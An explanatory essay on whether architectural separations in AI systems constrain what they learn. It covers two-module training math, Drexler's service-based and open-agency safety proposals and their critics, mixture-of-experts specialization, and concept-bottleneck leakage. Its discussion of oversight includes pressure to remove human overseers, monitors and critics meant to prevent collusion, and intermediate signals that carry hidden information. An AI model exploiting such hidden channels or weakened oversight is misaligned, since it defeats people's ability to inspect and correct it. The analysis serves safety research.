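# Do architectural separations in AI systems constrain what the systems learn?

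## What a separation is and what it could guarantee

An architectural separation is a design feature that divides an AI system into parts and limits what passes between them. A web-browsing assistant may use one model to plan and another to click. A chatbot may have a second model that screens its answers, and a medical classifier may have to turn an X-ray into a list of named findings before it offers a diagnosis. A part with its own parameters or its own place in the computation is called a module. Engineers like modules for practical reasons. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, mention that modules make faults easier to locate and let a team add functions without redesigning the whole system. Many people who work on AI safety also hope that a system whose parts have narrow jobs and narrow inputs can learn to do only what the division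 allows.

Designers, however, specify only the modules and the connections between them. Training determines what each module does by optimizing a score that usually does not measure whether the modules do their intended jobs.

### What training does to a two-part system

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the output they wanted. The gradient lists how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. Training nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this step many times.

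The smallest system with a separation in it has two modules, y = f(g(x)). Module g turns the input x into an intermediate signal h, and module f turns h into the output y. Perhaps the designer wants g to describe a scene and f to decide what to do about it. Write φ for the parameters of g and θ for those of f. Joint training, also called end-to-end training, adjusts both sets at once on a single loss L, which compares y with the right answer. The chain rule of calculus gives the two gradients:

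∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂θ

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂φ

The second line determines how training changes g. Its factors are, in order, how the loss changes with the output, how the output changes with the signal h, and how h changes with g's parameters. The middle factor depends on f, so training moves g in whatever direction makes its signal more useful to the current f. No term in the line corresponds to "describe the scene".

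Let M be any reversible recoding of the signal. If we replace g with a module that computes g and then applies M, and replace f with one that undoes M and then computes f, the new system gives the same output for every input. It therefore has the same loss on any amount of data. If the modules are flexible enough to learn the recoded version, a loss on y alone cannot favour the designer's code over the recoded one.

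Many current systems learn from a reward instead, a number that rates an outcome without specifying the right output. This is reinforcement learning, and it matters here because modules that exchange written messages often have no gradient running through the text between them. The reward gets across anyway. If g picks its message h at random with probability g(h | x), the gradient of the expected reward J is

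∂J/∂φ = E[ R · ∂ log g(h | x)/∂φ ]

where E denotes an average over many attempts and R is the reward for the final outcome. Messages that preceded good outcomes become more likely, whatever they meant. Some designs build the dependence in on purpose. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reasoning agent and several tool-using agents that learn together, with a rule that the agent which starts a step earns more when its partner's next output is better.

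Optimization pressure is the tendency of training to favour any change that improves the score, whether or not the designer wanted it. A module may therefore not take on the role its designer intended. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, the computer scientist Tobias Glasmachers (2017) wrote that these roles are "only suggested by the pre-defined network structure", and that it is hard even to check after training whether a module has taken on its role.

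### Information, function and meaning

A designer who points to a separation may be making a claim about information (this part receives only these inputs), function (this part does this job) or meaning (this signal stands for that fact about the world). A toy example shows why the claim about information does not justify the other two, though people often infer them from it.

An automatic door, for example, might have a badge reader, a beam across the doorway, and a security camera. It should open when the badge is valid and the doorway is clear. To protect privacy, the designer runs no wire from the camera to the door controller. The badge reader and the beam share a cable into module g, which sends a single bit, h, to module f. Module f also receives the beam signal directly and moves the door. The designer intends h to mean "badge valid" and f to combine it with the state of the doorway.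 Training scores only whether the door operates correctly.

| Badge valid | Doorway clear | Door should open | h as intended | h in a rival solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 1 |

In the rival solution, g works out whether the door must stay shut, and f opens the door whenever h is 0. This solution gets a perfect score. The claim about information still holds, because no setting of the parameters lets the camera image affect the door or gives f more than one bit from g. This is a guarantee by construction, meaning that fixed wiring or code secures the property for every value the learned parameters could take. The claim about function fails, because g now makes the whole decision and f relays it. The claim about meaning also fails, because a technician who reads h as "badge valid" will be wrong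 in three rows out of four.

Claims about information have limits too, because a system can infer some of what it does not receive. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that inference can make the limits of a component's knowledge less definite, but only to a degree. For example, nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. A component also cannot pass on information it lacks, however strange the code it uses to communicate with other components.

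### Four questions to ask of any separation

One can tell which of these claims a design supports by asking what information can cross the separation, which training signals reach each side, which parts are frozen, and what enforces the limit.

More information can often cross a separation than the architecture diagram suggests. A paragraph of text passed between two language models can carry far more than a one-bit signal, and it may carry information beyond its ordinary meaning.

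Training signals give information a second route into a component, separate from the wires that operate when the system runs. If a guard who watched the camera had supplied the right answers for the door, what the camera showed would have shaped the controller's parameters, even with no wire between the two. Designers can also choose a training signal that fits the component's role. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) contrasts an agent that learns only from a reward on its final answer with a planner that has its own score. An existing language model rates how complete the planner's use of tools was, and a separate summarizer then writes the answer. This objective does reward the planner's own job, to the extent that the judging model can recognise it. The drawback is that training now pushes the planner toward whatever that model scores highly.

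A frozen part is one whose parameters stay fixed while the rest of the system trains. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a large example. An orchestrator creates sub-agents and assigns them pieces of a task, and reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. Moonshot froze the sub-agents because training everything together can be unstable and makes it unclear which part deserves credit for a success. Freezing also prevents the sub-agents from drifting towards a private code, but the orchestrator can still adapt to them, including to their weaknesses. In the two-part system, freezing f stops f from changing but leaves the factor ∂y/∂h in the gradient of g.

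Some separations are enforced only by an instruction. In *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (2025), a planner and its workers are the same model with the same parameters, and only the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the input, determines which role the model plays. Every update meant to improve the workers therefore also changes the planner. The separation lasts only as long as the model follows the prompt, and further training can change whether it does. A separation enforced by a missing connection between components, or by fixed code that blocks certain actions, does not depend on what the model has learned.

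### Bounded services, and the reply from competition

Drexler makes the fullest argument that structure should bring safety. He proposed that AI would more naturally develop as a growing collection of services than as a single agent with general, superhuman ability and an open-ended goal, which much of the literature on AI risk had imagined. The collection would include the service of building new services, and in his view the services together could do anything such an agent could. He called this comprehensive AI services. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superb translation system would qualify, even though it needs wide knowledge of the world.

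Several of Drexler's reasons concern the boundaries between components. Developers can restrict what each component receives, monitor what passes between components, test each one separately and have independent systems check one another's work. A component trained with access to a good outside resource, such as a physics simulator, will tend not to develop the same ability internally, and its use of the resource will be visible. Drexler also argued that optimization pressure could help. Competitive systems have limited time and computing power, so strong optimization for a bounded task should remove whatever the task does not need, including any thoughts of world domination.

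The point about inputs concerns what information a component receives, and the system's design can guarantee this. For the point about focus to hold, which concerns what a component does, each component needs a bounded objective of its own. Joint training optimizes the whole system for its task, and the gradient determines each component's share of that task. Drexler warned that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and that levels of a system which designers keep apart "can be collapsed". He also warned that his measures would mitigate but not solve the problem of controlling general agents, and he did not present the structure as a proof of safety.

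Drexler later adapted the idea to language models in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). Generative models propose many plans, other models criticise them and help people choose, and further systems carry out the chosen steps within budgets and schedules. The essay states that this architecture describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them, so one very capable model could in principle fill every role, and safety then depends on how the roles are arranged. His more recent synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, holds that this kind of structure can produce trustworthy results even when no single component is reliable, because rivals, critics and monitors with different training make collusion difficult.

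A commenter on the 2023 essay pointed out that picking the best of four billion proposals conveys only about 32 bits about what the chooser wants, while a serious plan runs to thousands of bytes. So selection alone leaves nearly all of a plan's content to the system that wrote it. The commenter added that repeated rounds of feedback would convey far more.

The main reply to Drexler is about competition. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, the modules' roles and interfaces, though not to modularity itself. He expected systems built under that requirement to be very uncompetitive with systems that learn their roles and interfaces freely. Without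 the requirement, he argued, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any agent. He also doubted that the component that assigns work to the others could stay bounded, since it would need broad knowledge and long plans. Shah took the lesson of deep learning to be that end-to-end systems, once feasible, beat structured ones.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that there is economic pressure to remove human overseers. If an overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed, so the pressure to remove the overseer grows as the algorithm improves. Drexler's answer for slower, more important decisions was that a system able to make excellent strategic choices can equally well offer people excellent options with little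 delay. On end-to-end training, he doubted that anyone could devise one objective that would train conversation, driving and research well together. He added that separate training can cover situations that a single task rarely supplies, such as children chasing balls, which happens more often on playgrounds than on the roads where a driving system learns.

Joint training can also fail. Glasmachers stacked identical small modules, each of which had to compress one of ten symbols through four units and then reproduce it. One module learned easily, but each additional module increased the training effort roughly tenfold. With five modules, 80% of runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. He designed the task to cause this difficulty, so we cannot infer from it where practical systems reach their limit.

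Results since then give both sides some support. OpenAI's research assistant learned to plan and carry out long searches through end-to-end reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Deep Research* (2025). In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the product's two leaders explain that "you get what you optimize for" and that models combined without such training do much worse. However, *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) reports that splitting one small model into cooperating roles raised its score from 12.5% to 27.4% without further training, though it required three model calls per step. Reinforcement learning centred on the planner then raised scores further.

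Division of labour has survived on a large scale. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, cites up to 300 sub-agents for Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5. Ngo's narrower point, that people would stop specifying the roles, looks stronger. In K2.5, creating a sub-agent is one of the actions the orchestrator learns to take, so training partly determines how the work is divided. Developers can also use a separation and then discard it. *AgentArk* (2026) describes how to train a single model on the debates of a group of agents until it can imitate their criticism and revision in one pass through the network. An observer could read the criticism in the group's messages, but a single pass produces no such messages.

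## Whether modules inside one network specialize

A network that answers in a single pass can still have modules. Its designer can wire the neurons, the simple units that make up each layer, into groups with many connections inside each group and few between them. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections follow this pattern, and functional specialization is the degree to which each module does a distinct job.

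### Two modules that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether structurally separate modules specialize in function, in a setup that favoured specialization. They built a network from two modules and gave each its own picture of a handwritten digit. The modules were recurrent, meaning that their neurons pass signals to one another over several time steps. The correct answer was one module's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other module's digit otherwise. Each module needed only to identify its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

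Every neuron had links to all the neurons in its own module. Between the modules only a fraction p of the possible links existed, and Béna and Goodman varied p. They measured structural modularity with Q, a standard quantity in network theory. Q is the share of links that lie inside modules, minus the share that would lie there if someone rewired the network at random. A module of n neurons has n² internal links, and pn² links run from each module to the other, so the internal share is 1/(1 + p). Random rewiring would make it one half. Therefore

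Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible link between the modules exists and approaches 1/2 as those links disappear. For Q to exceed 0.4, 1 − p must exceed 0.8(1 + p), so p must be below 1/9. Modules of 25 neurons have 625 possible links in each direction, so at most 69 of them, about 11%, can exist.

No agreed measure of specialization exists, so Béna and Goodman used three. In the probing test, they froze the trained network and trained a new classifier to identify one of the digits from one module's activity. If the module is specialized, the classifier can identify that module's own digit but does poorly on the other. In the ablation test, they trained one classifier on the activity of both modules, silenced one module, and checked which digit the classifier got wrong. In the correlation test, they held one digit fixed, changed the other, and measured how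 similar a module's activity stayed.

Each score is rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, and a module's specialization is its score for one digit minus its score for the other. Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.50 and the specialization is 0.44. Even the intended solution would fall a little short of 1, because a module receives the other digit's parity. That narrows the other digit to five candidates, so a probe could guess it correctly one time in five.

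By all three measures, the modules specialized only weakly even when Q was above 0.4. Specialization rose steeply only as Q approached its maximum. This is probably because a few dozen links can carry far more than one bit, and the loss did not penalize heavy use of them.

### What pushes modules apart

Limited resources had the most reliable effect on specialization. When each module saw only one digit, the number of links between the modules mattered most, because a module could get information about the other digit only through those links. When both modules saw both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended instead on the size of the modules. They divided the work only when a single module had too few neurons to recognise both digits.

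Specialization also depended on the data. The modules specialized less when the two digits were often equal, because each digit then carried a good deal of information about the other. Real data contain many such correlations. For example, a picture of a horse is more likely to have a green background than a picture of a car. The modules specialized more when their inputs were drawn from separate sets of letters.

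A narrow layer of five neurons between the modules and the answer also increased specialization. Specialization was lower when each module had its own output and the more confident output was used as the answer. In that setup, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably also a division of labour, but their measures don't detect it.

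How much a module specialized, and on which digit, also changed while a network was running. With unchanging pictures and many links, specialization dropped when the modules first communicated and then stayed level. With noisy pictures, each time step brought new information worth exchanging, and specialization kept falling. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialize on it, and the second module switched once its own digit arrived.

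The networks were tiny, with two modules each. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that they looked for specialization only inside the groups they had wired. They would have missed a function spread over neurons in both modules. The experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that structural modularity is enough to produce specialization, but we cannot infer from it how strongly the parts of a large model specialize.

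### Knowing the right division in advance

Earlier work had already distinguished how useful a good division of work among modules is from whether training can find one. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie generated data from known rules in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022). In the simplest version, each example holds two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c for the rule that applies. The right answer is y = α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂. Ideally, each module would learn one rule. They compared four types of model, writing x for the numbers, ŷ for the prediction and ŷ_m for the output of module m.

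| Model | Prediction | What weights the modules |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | ŷ = f(x, c) | Nothing, as there is one large network |
| Modular | ŷ = Σ p_m ŷ_m | Each module's learned confidence p_m, computed from x and c |
| Modular-op | ŷ = Σ p_m ŷ_m | A learned function of the rule label, p = g(c) |
| GT-Modular | ŷ = Σ c_m ŷ_m | The rule label itself, which assigns one module to each rule |

GT-Modular, in which the researchers had correctly fixed the division of work among modules in advance, did best in 61.4% of the experiments. The modular model that had to learn its own division beat the monolithic one in 59.6% of direct comparisons, a modest margin. Learned divisions could collapse. In one example with four rules and four modules, one module never activated and another covered two rules. The advantage of specialization was large when there were many rules and small when there were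 few. A monolithic network with enough capacity can compute any function that the other three models can, so the ranking reflects which functions the models learn in training.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, turned this into a mathematical result for linear networks, which only multiply and add. They studied systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. One of their datasets has eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour, and each has its own position. The network must output directions that depend on the three features, and a memorised action unique to each object.

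The two parts of this task need different amounts of data. The directions involve only three independent features, so three well-chosen examples determine them. Three random examples are enough 57% of the time, and four 91% of the time. The memorised actions require all eight examples. Jarvis and colleagues proved that an undivided network trained by gradient descent never keeps the two parts separate on any dataset in this family, although a systematic solution that does so exists. The undivided network partly uses an object's position to predict the directions, which does not help with an object it has not seen. Modular networks could learn the systematic solution, but only if the modules divided the two parts of the task perfectly. Experiments with a nonlinear network that read handwritten numbers up to 999 showed the same pattern.

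The designer of such a network must already know the structure the modules are supposed to learn, which is feasible for eight toy objects but much less feasible for language.

### How experts in language models get their work

Most large language models now have modules whose roles nobody specifies. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. The router computes a score for each expert from the model's current representation x of the token. Only the experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

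y = Σ g_i E_i(x)

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and the weight g_i comes from the router's score for that expert and is 0 if the router did not select it. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts per token in each such layer. The design is meant to reduce computation by letting a large model process each token with a small part of its parameters.

When the router does not select an expert for a token, fixed code guarantees that the expert adds nothing to the layer's output for that token, and the token does not train that expert. But every selected expert receives the whole input x, and the router's parameters are learned, so the architecture does not assign any expert a subject.

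Left alone, routing tends to collapse onto a few experts. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early on also receives more training, improves, and attracts still more tokens. Developers usually counter this with a load-balancing loss, which *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) gives as

L = N Σ f_i p_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and p_i is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With four experts and one expert per token, an even split gives 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1, and sending everything to one expert gives 4.

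This term doesn't specify what an expert should do, but it can limit specialization when developers compute it over small batches. Training processes text in such batches, and the tokens in one batch often come from the same field. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) explains that if the loss is computed within each small batch, the router has to spread a batch of legal text evenly over all the experts, so no expert can specialize in law. Computing f_i over a much larger batch, as the developers of Qwen3 did, removes most of this pressure. Another solution, used in DeepSeek-V3, is to replace the loss term with a bias for each expert, a number that fixed rules raise or lower to even out the load.

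*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) compared two ways of balancing load across experts, using text from seven domains. Models with bias-based balancing had more even loads than models balanced by a loss term. Their experts also specialized more by domain, as measured by how much the choice of expert reveals about a text's domain (mutual information). Researchers have also tried to train for specialization directly, for example with the orthogonality and variance losses of *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025).

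### What the experts do

Individual experts mostly do not specialize in subjects such as mathematics or biology. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted exam questions into nine domains and recorded which experts three models routed them to. The sets of top experts for any two domains overlapped by about 87% on average. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight across domains. Such a committee appeared even in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose designers had added two always-active experts to handle general work so that the others would not have to.

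These numbers may overstate the overlap, because Wang and colleagues by default recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end alike. When they suppressed the committee in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the layers they highlight. But they acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, so the drop does not show that the committee matters more than other experts do.

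Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialize in narrow operations. One expert in OLMoE, a small open model, closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Another completes chemical names, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces and districts. The outputs of experts in late layers looked much less specialized when the researchers grouped the vocabulary into 10 broad clusters than when they used 5,000 fine ones.

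The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues found that committee members respond to question words and common words such as "the" and "in". An expert that handles such words performs a narrow function that every domain needs. Specialization by language also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 73.4% of the 128 experts in one base model served Hebrew and English about equally, while 56.2% of the experts in another favoured one language.

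Developers adopted mixture-of-experts models to save computation, and the idea that experts also make a model easier to understand was for years mostly conjecture. Individual neurons in ordinary models often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Herbst and colleagues tested whether experts help by training simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts in 12 models from as few neurons as possible. One neuron was often enough in mixture-of-experts models, while the classifiers for ordinary models usually needed more. Concepts were easier to detect from few neurons in models that ran a smaller share of their experts.

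Part of this advantage may come from the test's design. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues chose the best expert in the best layer, and a model with many experts offers more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

Their other evidence concerns whole experts. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert, and a second model tried to use the description to tell texts that activated the expert from texts that activated its neighbours. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then generated new sentences from the descriptions of 30 experts. For an expert that completes idioms, a sentence might contain "the elephant in the room", with "room" as the word the expert should make more likely. The described expert was usually among the eight in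 its layer that contributed most to the expected word. In 80% of control cases, the router did not select that expert. These contributions are linear estimates, which are weaker evidence than removing an expert and seeing what fails.

This is a measured gain in interpretability and is useful for navigating a model, but it does not show that an expert does only what its description covers. Herbst and colleagues warn against relying on such descriptions as a safety guarantee.

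### Training a network to be modular

Another approach trains an ordinary network with an extra loss term that rewards modularity. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) divided the neurons of a layer into clusters. They squared each connection's weight (its strength) and measured modularity as the share of the total that lay inside clusters. An ordinary image classifier with two clusters scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Training with the extra term could make the clusters almost independent, and in some small models this did not reduce performance.

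The extra term did not make the clusters specialize more. In an image classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in a network trained without the term also specialized in particular classes. In a language model trained on chemistry questions, neither version specialized, and the modular one performed worse.

Golechha and colleagues found one measurable benefit. When they removed every connection that did not contribute to recognising a given class, the remaining circuit was on average 61.25% larger in the ordinary image classifier than in the modular one, so the modular one leaves a researcher less to examine. But they concluded that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

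In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) added loss terms that influence how modules are used but do not constrain the connections. They split a layer of 512 neurons into four modules and, for each image, kept only the most active module on. One loss term rewards a confident choice of module for each image. The other rewards even use of the modules across many images, which prevents collapse. Neither term uses image labels, and nobody assigns data to modules, unlike in methods that mask gradients.

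On a set of 100 image classes, the mutual information between an image's class and its module was 0.649, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network and 0.049 in one trained with Golechha and colleagues' method. The maximum for four modules is ln 4, about 1.39. Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network. The modules tended to specialize in broad groups of classes, such as dogs or vehicles.

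The ablation results are less one-sided. In this layer of the competitive network, silencing a module reduced accuracy on its own classes by 11.0 percentage points more than on other classes. In the ordinary network, whose modules were arbitrary slices of the layer, the difference was 10.6 points. The competitive network was clearly ahead only in the next layer, by 18.2 points to 6.8. A module's selection can therefore reveal much about the input even if the module is hardly more necessary for that input than an arbitrary slice would be. Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialization but have not yet produced the complete, readable circuits they hope for.

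*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports a similar result in recurrent networks trained on a two-channel memory task. Even though the channels were independent, neurons handled a mixture of both unless the training objective explicitly penalised shared information between two groups of neurons.

Large language models, however, can develop specialized parts without architectural separations between them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, which covered language and formal, social and physical reasoning. For each task, the researchers identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. Disrupting these neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind and 2.5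 points on tasks of a different kind. The sets of neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were largely in the same layers, so a diagram of the architecture would not have revealed them.

Training on a broad range of text was apparently enough to produce this organization. But nothing in the architecture enforces it, and further training can change any of the connections it depends on.

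## Readable concept layers and the information that leaks through them

Han and colleagues had to search trained language models for neurons that specialize in one kind of reasoning. A designer can instead name the intermediate signals in advance and train the network to produce them. A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts through which all information about the input must pass before the final prediction. In the automatic door example, the training score did not require module g's bit to mean "badge valid". A concept bottleneck model can be trained with that requirement, because annotators supply the correct value of the signal as well as the correct final answer. Researchers can also train the same wiring in several ways, so these models offer the cleanest available comparison of how training affects a separation.

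### One architecture, three kinds of training

A common test set has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as whether the wings are black. The first module, the concept encoder g, takes a photograph x and produces an estimate ĉ_i for each concept. The second module, the head f, receives only these estimates and predicts the species. If g wrongly estimates that the wings are black, a birdwatcher can overwrite that estimate, and f computes a new prediction. Researchers call this an intervention.

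*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of training that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Here c stands for the annotators' concept values, y for the true species, and L_c and L_y for the losses on c and y.

| Training | What g minimizes | What f minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(c), y) |
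| Sequential | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(g(x)), y), with g frozen |
| Joint | λ L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y) | The same sum, at the same time |

In joint training, the weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to the final prediction. The task loss reaches the encoder through the head, as in any two-part system, and moves each concept estimate towards whatever helps the current head. The concept loss, weighted by λ, moves the estimate towards the concept's true value. At λ = 0, the middle layer is not trained to match the concepts, and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network. In the other two kinds of training, only the concept loss reaches the encoder.

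The form of the estimates also matters. Parisini and colleagues distinguish hard, soft and logit models. A hard model has parts that are trained independently, and it passes on only a yes or a no for each concept. The parts of soft and logit models are trained jointly. A soft model passes on probabilities, while a logit model passes on logits, the logarithms of odds, which can be any real number. Researchers usually count a probability as correct if it falls on the right side of 0.5, so 0.6 and 0.9 both count as "yes", but f can respond to them differently.

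### How one concept comes to encode the label

Leakage is information that a concept's representation carries beyond what the concept itself means. To measure it, Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, I(a, b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The uncertainty itself is the entropy, H(b). Leakage from concept i to the task is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y))

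This is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the learned concept removes, minus the share that the true concept would remove. Leakage between concepts i and j compares the learned pair with the true pair in the same way:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

Their simplest demonstration has two binary concepts and the label y = c₁ OR c₂. The last column below is an invented example of how a model could represent concept 1.

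| c₁ | c₂ | y | Faithful ĉ₁ | Leaky ĉ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The leaky version has perfect concept accuracy, since every value is on the right side of 0.5. But a head can always predict the label correctly from whether ĉ₁ exceeds 0.25, without using concept 2. If the four rows are equally likely, H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true concept 1 provides 0.31 bits about the label and the leaky version provides all 0.81, so CTL₁ is 0.50/0.81, or 0.62. The leaky version also carries half a bit about concept 2, although the true concepts share no information.

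Parisini and colleagues trained three models on a task of this kind. In the hard model, the estimates for concept 1 clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a group near 0.5 where the model's prediction was uncertain. In the soft model with λ = 1, the estimates also varied with the label and with concept 2, yet concept accuracy was essentially the same as in the hard model. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of the estimates looked more like the label's than concept 1's.

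The second row of the table shows why λ has this effect. In that row, concept 1 is absent but the label is 1, so raising ĉ₁ can lower the label loss while increasing the concept loss. Suppose training raises ĉ₁ from 0.01 to 0.9. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the concept loss rises by about 2.3. This adds about 2.3 to the total loss at λ = 1, but only 0.023 at λ = 0.01, where raising the head's confidence in the right label from 97% to 99.5% is enough to offset it.

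Independent training with binary concepts removes both the training pressure to leak and the capacity for it. No gradient from the task reaches the encoder g, so g is not rewarded for adding information about the label. The head is trained on the annotators' values rather than g's estimates, so it cannot learn a code hidden in those estimates. Rounding then deletes the fine differences that could carry such a code. The encoder may still make mistakes that happen to correlate with the label, but training neither encourages these mistakes nor teaches the head to use them. Both leakage scores were statistically indistinguishable from zero in the hard models that Parisini and colleagues measured.

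The architecture guarantees only the rounding, which limits each concept to one bit. Joint training can still change what that bit means, as it could for the automatic door, so a hard model could lose its protection if someone later fine-tunes it jointly on the task.

### What happens when a person corrects a concept

Correcting concept values reveals a code that doesn't show up in accuracy scores. In the second row of the table, replacing the leaky 0.4 with the true value 0 changes the head's answer from right to wrong. Parisini and colleagues looked for this effect in pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. They set every concept to its true value and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a separate head trained on true concepts.

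| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Points lost after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 |
| Tabular | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 |
| 2D shapes | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 |
| 2D shapes | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 |

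The last model classified everything correctly on its own, but was right only about a third of the time after a person had confirmed or corrected all six of its concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes the same point about accuracy with a model that recognises whether a person in a picture is male. The model stored the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper measures leakage by training one simple classifier on the true values of the concepts that should reveal least about the label, and another on the model's estimates of those values. Any advantage of the second classifier counts as leakage.

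### What causes leakage

A low λ is one cause of leakage, but raising λ does not remove it altogether. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, leakage stopped falling before it reached zero. When λ was about 10 or higher, the concept loss could interfere with learning the task, and on the tabular data only three of five training runs exceeded 90% task accuracy. Logit models leaked more than soft ones even at their best setting, since a logit can carry more information than a yes-or-no concept needs.

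An incomplete list of concepts was the most consistent of the other causes of leakage. Parisini and colleagues removed many of the concepts from five datasets and trained soft models at three levels of λ. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ. Their medical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts describes. If the training data contain hints of spread, the model may store them in "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

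A head that is too simple can also make the concepts less trustworthy. Designers often choose a linear head, which only adds up weighted concepts, because people can read its weights. But when the label depended on combinations of concepts that a linear head cannot represent, leakage rose in seven of nine cases because the encoder took over part of the head's computation.

### Leakage without joint training

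Joint training increases leakage but is not necessary for it. In sequential training, the encoder gets no training signal from the task, but the head learns from the encoder's actual outputs, which can contain information about the image beyond the intended concepts. *GlanceNets* (2022) describes an early test of leakage without joint training. Researchers train an encoder on only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", with no further task. They then show it the other eight digits and train a classifier to tell odd from even using only the encoder's two estimates. Neither concept is informative about whether one of these digits is odd, so accuracy above 50% means leakage.

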